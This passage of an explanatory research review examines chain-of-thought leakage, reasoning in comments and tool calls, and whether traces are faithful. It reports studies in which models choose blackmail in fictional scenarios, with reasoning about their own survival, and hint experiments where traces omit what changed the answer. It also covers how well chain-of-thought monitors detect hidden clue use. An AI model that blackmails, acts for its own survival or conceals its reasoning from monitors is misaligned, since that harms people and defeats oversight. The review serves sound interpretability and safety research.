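Each test used 180 responses. Without any exchange, the trained model got 74 right and the original got 34, so training had added 40 correct answers. With the original model's values in the eight directions, the trained model got 44 right, losing 75% of that gain. In the reverse test, the original model got 54 right with the trained model's values, which is 50% of the gain. The researchers repeated both tests with other sets of eight directions.

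| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight in which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight chosen at random | −3% | 10% |

The 10% for random directions amounts to only four answers and could easily be chance. The main effect is much larger, and the researchers chose the number of directions, the layers and the main comparison before they saw any AIME results. Removing the shift also cut the trained model's responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens and its reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9.

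These results show that most of the gain depends on the model being in a state similar to think mode. The reward may still have taught the model a new skill, because if it could use that skill only while reasoning at length, removing the long reasoning would remove the skill's benefit too.

### The attention heads that read the empty block

A transformer has many attention heads, and each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token. The empty block can affect the response only through these heads. In the original models, about 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention.

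The researchers stopped the 5% of heads that attended most to the block from attending to it. This alone moved the original 8-billion-parameter model most of the way to think mode, with an $\alpha$ of 0.78. Doing the same to a random 5% of heads gave an $\alpha$ of 0.03.

They then copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. Copying one head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the shift caused by training. The head in the same position in the 4-billion-parameter model reproduced 37%, and a head in the smallest model reproduced 54%. All three are among the heads that attend most to the empty block, so training seems to have changed how the models respond to the switch. The percentages can't be added, because heads affect one another. The tests also used fixed text and measured only activations, so they don't show how much accuracy depends on any one head.

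### Why correct answers favour thinking

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training signal. They sampled 20 responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model to each of 256 questions, divided them into groups of five and calculated the GRPO advantages. Correct responses ranked on average only 3 percentile points higher than incorrect ones in the same group on the judge's score for how much a response resembled thinking.

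To test whether this small difference mattered, they took one training step from the original model and measured the change in $\alpha$.

| Weight given to each response | Change in $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Its GRPO advantage | +0.0075 |
| Its advantage, using right responses only | +0.0072 |
| Its advantage, using wrong responses only | +0.0057 |
| The advantages, shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
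| The same positive weight for all | +0.0006 |

Rewarding right responses moved the model toward think mode, and so did penalising wrong ones. The shift did not appear when the same advantages were shuffled among the same responses, so it evidently depends on which responses were right, not just on training on the model's own text. This works like the planning gradient, since responses that resembled thinking succeeded slightly more often.

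The test covers only the first step of training, and the researchers report only one shuffle. Its result is almost a third as large as the main effect, which suggests that chance can move $\alpha$ noticeably, though it would take more shuffles to measure how much.

### How far the result extends

The study used one model family and 90 mathematics problems, with two responses to each, and ran the exchange and single-step tests only on the largest model. Developers had already trained all three models to think before this training began. Their reasoning is therefore demonstrated text (step 1), even though the prompt discouraged it (step 5). The study is good evidence that an outcome reward can bring back a trained habit, but it can't show whether a reward would produce the same reasoning in a base model.

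*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) found a similar effect in a second model family. Liu and Honavar trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B in no-think mode and tested them on 120 competition problems. In nine trained versions that had become more accurate and had moved toward think mode, reversing the shift along a single direction removed 42–79% of the accuracy gain. Adding the think direction to the untrained models recovered 92–110% of the best trained version's gain.

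In two versions of the model that training had made worse, the activations had moved away from think mode, and reversing that shift raised accuracy. So when reversing the shift lowered accuracy in other versions, the cause was probably not general damage to the model, which would have lowered accuracy in these two as well.

Zhu and colleagues removed only 22% of the gain when they exchanged a single direction, much less than Liu and Honavar did. Zhu and colleagues defined their direction by having the model read the same text in both modes, while Liu and Honavar compared the texts the model wrote in each mode. Liu and Honavar's direction may therefore also capture the difference between long, reflective writing and short answers.

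Liu and Honavar also found that supervised fine-tuning moved the Qwen models more than twice as far toward think mode as GRPO did at the same accuracy. The leakage can therefore come from other kinds of training as well as from outcome rewards.

### Reasoning in tool calls and comments

In all these experiments the reasoning moved into the visible answer, but a model that can use tools can also reason in its tool calls. Ronacher writes that older models with thinking disabled sometimes reasoned in the bash tool, which runs commands on a computer. They used the `echo` command, which prints text, and sent its output to `/dev/null`, which discards it.

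Such a command does nothing useful on the computer, but the model can read its text when it continues, so it works like a comment in a program. Ronacher's remark is an anecdote, and he doesn't name the models, say how often this happened or give an example.

Researchers have also produced this behaviour deliberately. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes turning off a model's built-in reasoning and forcing it to start by calling a tool with a single text field, presented as a scratchpad for working through the problem. The tool only returned the word "Received", but the model's notes stayed in the conversation. This shows that a tool call can hold reasoning, but because the researchers asked for it, it doesn't show how often models would do the same unprompted.

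According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model is meant to answer more concisely, "without showing its work", when extended thinking is off. This statement doesn't measure how often the model does so. The closest recorded case of reasoning returning in comments is still DeepSeek-Prover-V2's non-CoT mode, but nobody counted the comments.

Researchers who count comments with thinking on and off could also count reasoning in tool calls. They couldn't make this comparison with every new model. *Capable yet Parsimonious* notes that Astra, for example, has no setting to disable its built-in reasoning.

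### A score for "hidden" reasoning

Models may also reason when the prompt neither asks for it nor forbids it. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. They give a model each question with three prompts. One asks for step-by-step reasoning, one asks for the answer alone, and a neutral one contains only the question and a standard line telling the model it is a helpful assistant.

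For each response they measure six features. These include how uncertain the model is about its next token, whether it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and whether an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog lowers its accuracy. They treat the measurements as a point in six-dimensional space. If $D$ is the distance between two points, the score for a question is

$$D(\text{neutral},\text{answer only})-D(\text{neutral},\text{step by step}).$$

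If the neutral response is 3 units from the answer-only response and 1.5 from the step-by-step one, the score is +1.5. A positive score means the model behaves more as if someone had asked it to reason.

Singh and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on 50 GSM8K problems. Adjusted for response length, the score was +1.87 for the Thinking version, which was trained to reason before answering, and +1.41 for the Instruct version, which was trained mainly to follow instructions. As controls, they used simple sums and factual questions that shouldn't need several steps of reasoning. Without the length adjustment, five of eight control tests gave significantly positive scores, so the unadjusted score partly reflected how much the model wrote. With the adjustment, only one control score was significantly positive, and only barely.

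The word "hidden" is misleading, because the models wrote much of this text in plain view. Singh and colleagues say that the score doesn't prove that an unseen trace exists. The score also depends on how the test is designed. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gave the Instruct version much higher scores than the Thinking version, while the full paper gives the Thinking version higher scores on GSM8K. The abstract also reported a clear result for the Instruct version on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but that result disappeared after the length adjustment. Both versions got only 40% of the GSM8K problems right even when asked to reason, which is low for these models and may mean that some answers were cut off or misread.

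The response lengths are easier to interpret than the score. When Singh and colleagues asked for only the answers to 500 GSM8K problems, the Instruct version wrote 24 tokens on average and the Thinking version wrote 575. The Thinking version's template always opens a think block, which conflicts with the request for only the answer.

For the main experiment, the researchers closed the think block themselves after inserting a sentence in which the model claims to have finished thinking. With the neutral prompt, the Thinking version still wrote a median of 1,012 tokens per StrategyQA answer. The median fell to 6 when the prompt also asked for only the answer.

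## Whether the model uses what it writes

A model may reason in its answer when thinking is switched off, or fill its programs with comments, but this doesn't show that the result depends on the text, because training can leave in text that has no effect. To test whether the model uses the text, researchers have to change it, keep everything else the same and see whether the result changes.

### What each test can show

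The common tests answer slightly different questions.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole trace and ask for the answer | Whether the model needs to write before it answers | Whether it needs the content or only the extra computation |
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | When the answer stops changing | Whether an early sentence mattered by leading to later ones |
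| Insert an error | Whether the answer follows the written text | If the answer stays right, whether the model ignored the error or repaired it |
| Replace the trace with filler | Whether the content matters as well as the length | Whether the filler itself confused the model |
| Resample one step | How much a sentence changes the chance of each answer | Which part of the sentence made the difference |
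| Read the forming answer from the activations | How early the answer is available inside the model | Whether the model uses that information |

Some of these tests work best together. If accuracy falls when the trace is removed but recovers when filler replaces it, the model needed the extra computation, not the words. If accuracy stays low with filler, the words probably mattered.

### Why an altered trace can mislead

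Models are good at repairing damaged reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted correct traces from nine models at five points each. At each point they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The same model then continued from the altered text eight times. A trace counted as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, and in most settings nearly all the traces were robust.

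The models may still have used their traces. They could keep writing after the change, and irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the traces more than 200% longer, so the models may have redone the damaged work. The researchers also kept only problems that all nine models could solve, which makes a lost step easier to replace. An error test is more informative if the model has to answer immediately, before it can repair the error.

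The opposite mistake is also possible, because a drop in accuracy after an edit can come from a change in style even when the meaning stays the same. In one of the seven changes, another language model paraphrased the trace so far. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the content was the same. Accuracy still fell, and the paraphrased traces contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "wait".

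Edits may also produce text that the model would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much this matters in fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Some sentences were written by people, and others came from different models or from the same model's reasoning in other contexts. All three kinds had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail or report.

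The researchers then had the model itself generate candidate sentences at the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4% of the resampled sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 24.5–27.6% of the others. A sentence generated for that exact point may also contain details that a general warning lacks, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. Still, it shows that an experiment with handwritten edits can badly underestimate how much a model uses its trace.

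The model may repeat a deleted sentence's idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

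I put less weight on the finding about plans. If the model never plans blackmail in a response, it very likely doesn't choose blackmail there, so filtering out the plans is close to selecting for the outcome. The finding about survival doesn't have this weakness, since the model could easily leave out the sentences about survival and still choose blackmail.

### A test for comments

The Absolute Zero Reasoner and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 papers report comments that looked like plans, but neither paper tests whether the comments helped. Deleting comments from a finished program can't change its pass rate, so a test has to alter them while the model is still writing.

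Researchers could give a model the same programming tasks under four conditions:

- Allowed: the model writes as usual.
- Banned: the sampling routine blocks comments, including text strings that serve as notes.
- Shuffled: whenever the model finishes a comment, software replaces it with a comment of similar length from one of the model's programs for another task.
- Falsified: software replaces the comment with a plausible but wrong one. In the earlier function that counts multiples, "multiples up to a - 1" could become "multiples up to a".

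If the model reasons before it writes the program, that reasoning should be identical in all four conditions. Otherwise a comment might appear useless only because it repeats a plan from the reasoning block, or the effect of a change in the plan might be mistaken for an effect of the comment.

The pass rates below are invented. Each row is a possible outcome of the experiment, with 1,000 programs per condition.

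| Interpretation | Allowed | Banned | Shuffled | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the comments helps | 70% | 58% | 57% | 41% |
| Writing comments helps, whatever they say | 70% | 58% | 69% | 68% |
| The comments are decoration | 70% | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| The model follows comments but doesn't need them | 70% | 70% | 69% | 50% |
| The model's own comments do harm | 62% | 70% | 69% | 50% |

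In the first row, irrelevant comments are no better than none, so the benefit must come from the content of the real comments. In the second row, irrelevant comments work as well as real ones, which would suggest that the model benefits from the extra tokens. The third row is the result we would expect if the comments had no effect.

In the fourth row, false comments lower the pass rate by 20 points, so the model clearly uses them, but banning comments doesn't lower the pass rate. The model can evidently write correct code without comments, so falsifying them isn't enough to show that it needs them. In the last row, banning comments raises the pass rate by eight points, and irrelevant comments barely lower it. The likely cause is that the model follows its own comments, which are too often wrong.

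If two conditions have the same true pass rate of 70% and each is tested on 1,000 independent programs, the difference between their measured pass rates has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of one point, but almost never a gap of 12.

The usual confounds apply to these tests. A model that can't write comments may put the same information into variable names. It may also do worse because it rarely saw uncommented code in training. A short period of training without comments would help check this. After a false comment, the model might write a second comment that corrects it.

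Resampling would avoid some of these problems. At each point where the model wrote a comment, researchers could sample many continuations and keep the ones that go straight to code. They could then compare the pass rates of programs that continue from the comment with those of programs that go straight to code. The model might have produced either version, so neither would be unusual input. This works only if the model sometimes skips the comment.

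### Models told to reason in code or in comments

In a partial version of the falsified condition, *Talking to Itself While Coding* found that comments supplied before the code helped only when they were correct. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, compared code and comments more directly, though on mathematics problems. They told GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to reason only in executable code, only in comments, in both, or not at all. A fifth condition allowed an ordinary chain of thought.

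Without a token limit, comments alone matched or beat an ordinary chain of thought in most combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, Gemini scored 100% with comments and 89% with a chain of thought. Written reasoning of some kind mattered most on problems from HMMT, a difficult student competition, where three of the models scored only 3–10% when they had to answer directly. Gemini still scored 50%.

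Su and colleagues then limited each model's tokens on AIME problems to a fraction of what it had used in the same condition without a limit. At 30% of the usual length, Gemini scored 43% with code and 0% with comments. At 50%, it scored 47% with code and still 0% with comments. Grok was much less sensitive to the limit. At 30%, it scored 90% with either code or comments alone and 80% with both.

The researchers suggest that a partial program preserves more of its meaning than a partial sentence, and that switching between code and comments wastes tokens. A simpler explanation is that in the code conditions a computer ran the program to get the answer, while a model reasoning in comments had to do the arithmetic itself. A response in comments could also have scored zero because it reached the limit before stating an answer. The reported percentages would fit a test of 30 problems, in which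 case Grok's 10-point gap is only three problems.

Models sometimes scored lower when their reasoning was cut short than when they weren't asked to reason at all. With its chain of thought cut to half the usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17%, compared with 53% when told to answer directly. Gemini scored 17% with its chain of thought cut to 10% of the usual length and 67% without one. These results are poor evidence that the unfinished reasoning misled the models, because a missing answer counts the same as a wrong one.

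The larger limitation is that the system prompt asked for these comments (step 2 on the scale), so they weren't unprompted. They also replaced the code, so they couldn't guide it. The condition that allowed both comments and code is closer to an ordinary commented program, but the researchers didn't remove or alter the comments there.

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a short plan and then do the rest of its reasoning in Python blocks. They fine-tuned it on 12,200 examples from a larger model that had been prompted to put its reasoning in comments, and then trained it with outcome rewards. The model averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems. In 99.2% of its responses, the final answer had appeared in a program's output.

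That figure is evidence that the model relied on running code, though it would also include programs that only confirmed an answer the model already had. The researchers didn't remove the comments, so the figure isn't evidence about whether the model used them. In the solution they print, the model had to count the integers up to 100 that equal $a+b+ab$ for two different positive integers. Its first program gave 70, the right answer. The model then wrote a comment explaining why the loop could stop early, rewrote the loop and got 70 again. Three more programs checked the result in other ways. The comment was correct, but the first program had no error to fix.

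### Steps that barely affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step of an ordinary reasoning trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and made the model answer right after it, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too.

Let $y^*$ be the model's answer after the full trace. With the earlier steps intact, let $a_1$ be the probability of $y^*$ after the original step and $a_0$ the probability after the altered step. Let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the same two probabilities with the earlier steps altered. The researchers define a "true-thinking score":

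$$\mathrm{TTS}=\tfrac12\left(|a_1-a_0|+|b_1-b_0|\right).$$

The first difference shows whether the answer needs the step, and the second shows whether the step can lead to the answer when the text before it is unreliable. Suppose altering the step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are wrong. The score is then ½(0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. The step contains useful information, but it looks useless on the first test because other steps contain the same information.

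The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. Influential steps were rare even in harder problems. When a 7-billion-parameter model solved AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

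These percentages depend on the cutoff, and the method suits calculations better than plans. Altering a few numbers barely changes a sentence such as "I'll try induction", and a plan may not affect an answer that the model has to give immediately. Some steps scored as decorative could have shaped later text.

Steps that can each be removed alone without harm may still be necessary as a group, so removing many at once is a better test of whether the model needs them. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. A 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 300 shortened traces also wrote shorter responses on MATH, down from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but these figures give a third.

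Whether a model uses a written step can depend on the model's internal state, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which steps it will use. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations for a step with altered numbers that the model had been ignoring. In a Qwen2.5 model on AMC competition problems, this turned 55.0% of right answers into wrong ones at the most effective layer, compared with 4.0% for a random change of the same size.

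### Checks after the first answer

Text that a model doesn't use is easiest to find after the model has reached an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to find every point where a response arrived at a candidate answer, and people who checked 426 of these points agreed with 94% of them. They then looked at how the answer changed from one candidate to the next.

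The model's first answer didn't change in over 90% of cases. The share of cases in which a wrong answer became right was mostly below 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of omitting this text by training a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stopping Qwen3-8B there. Its responses became 29.9% shorter, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of the loss could come from the detector stopping the model too early, but the later checks evidently helped accuracy.

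Training with outcome rewards did little to improve the checks that models make after their first answer. In two models compared before and after this training, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the additional gain from later checks grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This suggests that much of the rechecking in such models is a habit that the reward does not penalize. Training may still improve checks made before the first answer, whose effect is included in the first answer's accuracy. The injected-error test for "wait" in OLMo-3 covered checks of that kind.

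Confirmatory checks can also be useful training data. Models fine-tuned on responses that ran to the sixth candidate answer scored about 4 points higher than models fine-tuned on responses cut off after the first, even though both training sets had the same number of tokens. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

### Plans and the calculations they start

The tests give the most conflicting results for plans. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of each sentence in two ways. They interrupted the model before and after the sentence and forced an answer each time. They also let the model continue to the end, 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, where the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different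 meaning.

They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after a different sentence and $Q(a)$ its probability after the original one. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has one right answer and one common wrong one. If the model is right 80% of the time after the sentence and 50% of the time after a replacement, the divergence is about 0.22.

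Calculations were the most important kind of sentence when importance was measured with forced answers. When it was measured by resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

One problem that Bogdan and colleagues discuss shows how both results can be true. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model has settled on 20 and then writes that it will check by converting the number to decimal. If it had to answer then, it would probably still give 20, because it hasn't done the conversion. If it can continue, the conversion makes 19 much more likely. Someone measuring with forced answers would attribute the change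 to the calculation, although the plan led the model to do it.

This is the best evidence here that written plans can affect results, but the sample is small. The main analysis covers 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on 10 problems. The researchers chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, where a change of direction can affect the result most. The sentences were also part of ordinary reasoning, and a plan in a comment may have less influence if the model has already decided what to do in the text before the program.

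### Traces from the wrong maze

A model can benefit from writing a trace even if the trace is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from only the mazes and their solutions. Others also learned from traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, which list the cells the search considers on its way to the goal. A third group learned from traces swapped between mazes, so each trace had the right format but described a search through a different maze.

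The table gives the percentage of mazes that each model solved. The cave-like mazes have open areas and loops, and no model had trained on them.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | n/a | 56.2% | 89.1% |
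| Random walls | Cave-like | n/a | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did at least as well as the other models. A program checked every step of every trace, so this result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what the text meant.

Outcome rewards can raise a model's accuracy while making its right answers less likely to come with a valid trace. After GRPO, the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on the same kind of maze, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed near 97–98% for the model trained on mazes without loops.

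The traces may still have helped the models solve the mazes. The researchers changed the training data but didn't delete or alter the traces while the trained models were solving mazes. A model could use the extra tokens for computation whatever they appear to mean, and the large advantage over training on solutions alone suggests that the traces contributed something. Swapped traces may have worked because a model trained on them learns to find the path from the maze itself, while a model trained on correct traces learns to depend on its trace and fails when the trace goes wrong. Deleting or replacing the traces at test time would help to check this.

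The result also may not carry over fully to models that reason in words, since the maze models weren't pretrained on human text. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on the maze data. But in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, placeholder text as long as real reasoning gave Llama no benefit, so meaningless tokens don't help on every task.

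### Answers that settle before the text ends

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's activations while it is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a language model that tried to work out the answer from the text so far.

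The probes identified the final answer much earlier than the monitor did. The difference was largest on easy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that often requires only recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models' reasoning looked more like a real search for the answer.

A probe shows that information about the answer is present, but the model may still be considering alternatives. Boppana and colleagues therefore also used the probes to decide when to stop the model and take its answer. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Evidently, the model didn't need much of the text it wrote on the easy questions to reach its answer.

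They also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the predicted answer. This is evidence against treating all such moments as decoration. It doesn't show that the words caused the shifts, since a change inside the model could have produced both. The result is also consistent with the finding that most checks after a first answer change nothing, because a model can repeat an answer many times without expressing doubt.

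### Easy and hard problems

Models seem to depend more on their traces when problems are hard. If a model can answer in one pass, the steps it writes can add little. This fits the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, although the two tests also differ in how much they rely on recall. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, responses to the relatively easy MATH-500 problems became 49.4% shorter and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. On the 2025 AIME, responses became 23.2% shorter and accuracy fell by 5.8 points. The models also reached their first answer earlier on easier problems and then rechecked it more often, although an efficient solver would recheck easy problems less.

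Difficulty isn't the only influence. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps on MATH, although they should find the same problems easier and so might be expected to have more. Kimi-K2.6 was an exception, with a larger share than some smaller models.

An experiment on comments would therefore need tasks of varying difficulty for the model being tested, measured by how often it passes them with comments banned. If the model passes 99% of easy tasks under all four conditions, its comments will appear to make no difference, even if similar comments help it on tasks it passes only half the time.

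## Whether the trace explains what the model did

People often read a trace to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Deleting or altering the trace measures causal use, the degree to which the result depends on what the trace says. A good explanation also needs faithfulness, the degree to which the trace reports the considerations that produced the result. A trace can have either property without the other, so these tests can't show whether it is a good explanation.

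### An omitted hint and a late report

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a line of metadata that gives the answer as C. Without that line, the model usually picks A. With it, the model writes a plan to rule out the options one at a time, follows the plan, makes an arithmetic mistake that rules out A, and ends up at C. The trace has high causal use because the answer depends on the written steps, and correcting the mistake would bring the model back to A. But its faithfulness is low because the metadata changed the answer and doesn't appear in the trace.

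Suppose the model answers C immediately and then writes that it took the answer from the metadata. If removing the metadata changes the answer to A, the report is true, but it can't have influenced the answer because the model wrote it afterwards.

An experiment could measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the text of the trace. Researchers would take a trace written with the hint, cut it off before it states an answer, place it after the same question without the hint, and ask the model for the answer. Suppose the model picks C, the hinted answer, in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. If it picks C 65% of the time when given the trace but not the hint, 45 of the 60 points pass through the text. If it picks C 25% of the time, only 5 points do. A trace that leaves out the hint is unfaithful in both cases, but in the first a careful reader could find the step that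 biases the answer toward C.

Tests of whether a model's answer depends on its trace can mislead about whether the trace is faithful. A step that doesn't affect the answer may still accurately describe what the model did. If a probe can detect the answer early in the trace, that shows only that the model could have stopped writing sooner.

### Hint experiments

Nobody can list all the considerations behind an answer, so researchers add one themselves and check whether the trace mentions it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an early experiment of this kind by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which changed the final answers but didn't appear in any of the traces. The essay treats the traces as roughly constant across each set, and concludes that the results rule out a simple picture in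 which the question affects the answer only through the trace. That doesn't quite follow, because traces that all omit a feature can still differ in other ways, as in the metadata example, where the hint affects the answer through a mistake in the trace.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the method to 12 reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 responses. The researchers counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint pointed to. This happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted responses, or 29%. Two independent classification systems then checked whether each of those traces acknowledged the hint.

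Some of these changes could be due to chance. Suppose asking the same question twice without a hint gives a different answer 9% of the time, spread evenly over three other options. About 3% of the hinted responses, or roughly 1,080, would then switch to the hinted option even if the hint did nothing. Their traces would count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Researchers could estimate how many such cases to expect by asking each question several times without a hint.

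Another problem with classifying only the influenced responses is that it doesn't show whether the model mentions the hint more often when the hint changed the answer. Unless it does, a mention is not evidence of influence. For example, a model might mention the hint in 40% of the traces where the hint changed the answer and in 40% of the traces where it didn't. A reader then couldn't use a mention to judge whether the hint had mattered.

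### What a missing mention shows

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper, argues against treating a trace as an explanation of how a model reasoned. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, with 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. These samples are small, but they suggest that researchers commonly treat traces as explanations.

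*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint experiments can't support strong conclusions about faithfulness. It argues that counting a trace as unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention the hint assumes that a model's internal computation can be translated cleanly into a step-by-step account. A transformer computes many things in parallel, so any account of a few hundred words will leave most of them out.

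The objection is right about omissions in general, but it is weaker when the omitted item changed the answer. If a loan officer approves an application because the applicant is a friend, then writes a report that discusses only income, the report leaves out the fact a reviewer needed. The objection works better against the inference that, because models rarely mention simple hints in their traces, traces are useless for everything else. A model can use a simple hint without writing out any steps, so there is little reason to expect the trace to mention it.

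### When a model can't do the task without writing

The main evidence for reading traces despite these omissions comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recommends treating a trace more as a tool the model uses for work that needs memory or planning than as an account of its reasoning. If a model needs this tool to reason about something, the text should contain signs of that reasoning. METR thinks many dangerous kinds of reasoning, such as planning concealed sabotage, are complex enough for models to benefit from writing them out.

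METR began by repeating tests that Anthropic had run on its Claude models. In these tests, a model gets a question it can't solve and a clue that gives away the answer. One clue is a made-up grading function that accepts only the answer A, and another is a statement that a Stanford professor favours A. If the model answers correctly, the researchers infer that it used the clue and check whether the trace mentions it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR got the same results as Anthropic, within the margin of error.

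But the original questions were multiple-choice, so a model could reach the right answer by guessing. METR replaced them with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those the model got wrong in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues that ranged from simple to complex. One gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model has to work out that the phrase has 54 characters before it can answer 4,056.

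METR then estimated how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything first. It called a clue trivial if the model gave the clued answer a probability of at least 99%, and said it required a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. Anthropic's three clues were trivial for every model METR tested, so models' failure to mention these clues is weak evidence about reasoning that takes several steps.

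The results depend on the definition of faithfulness. METR's strict definition requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. Its relaxed definition also accepts a trace that contains every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, but says the numbers came from a dream, its trace meets only the relaxed definition. If it attributes the answer 23 to divine inspiration and shows no working, its trace meets neither.

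Models were not reliably faithful under the strict definition, even with complex clues, but they were almost always faithful under the relaxed one when a clue required a chain of thought. Among 21,272 responses to such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

The relaxed definition is lenient because a person without the clue might believe the story about the dream. METR therefore also tested whether a reader without the clue could tell that the model had used one. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the output, and asked whether the model had solved the problem itself. o3 identified 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly judged 96.2% of the others. Even for trivial clues, it identified about 99%.

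A monitor would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the responses with clues came from problems that the model couldn't solve, while the others came from problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts. The detector could have relied partly on signs of a failed solution, which would be missing when a model cheats on a task it could have done honestly. Second, clue use was common in the test data. If only 100 of 100,000 responses used a clue, a detector with the same error rates would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others, or 38 false alarms for each real case.

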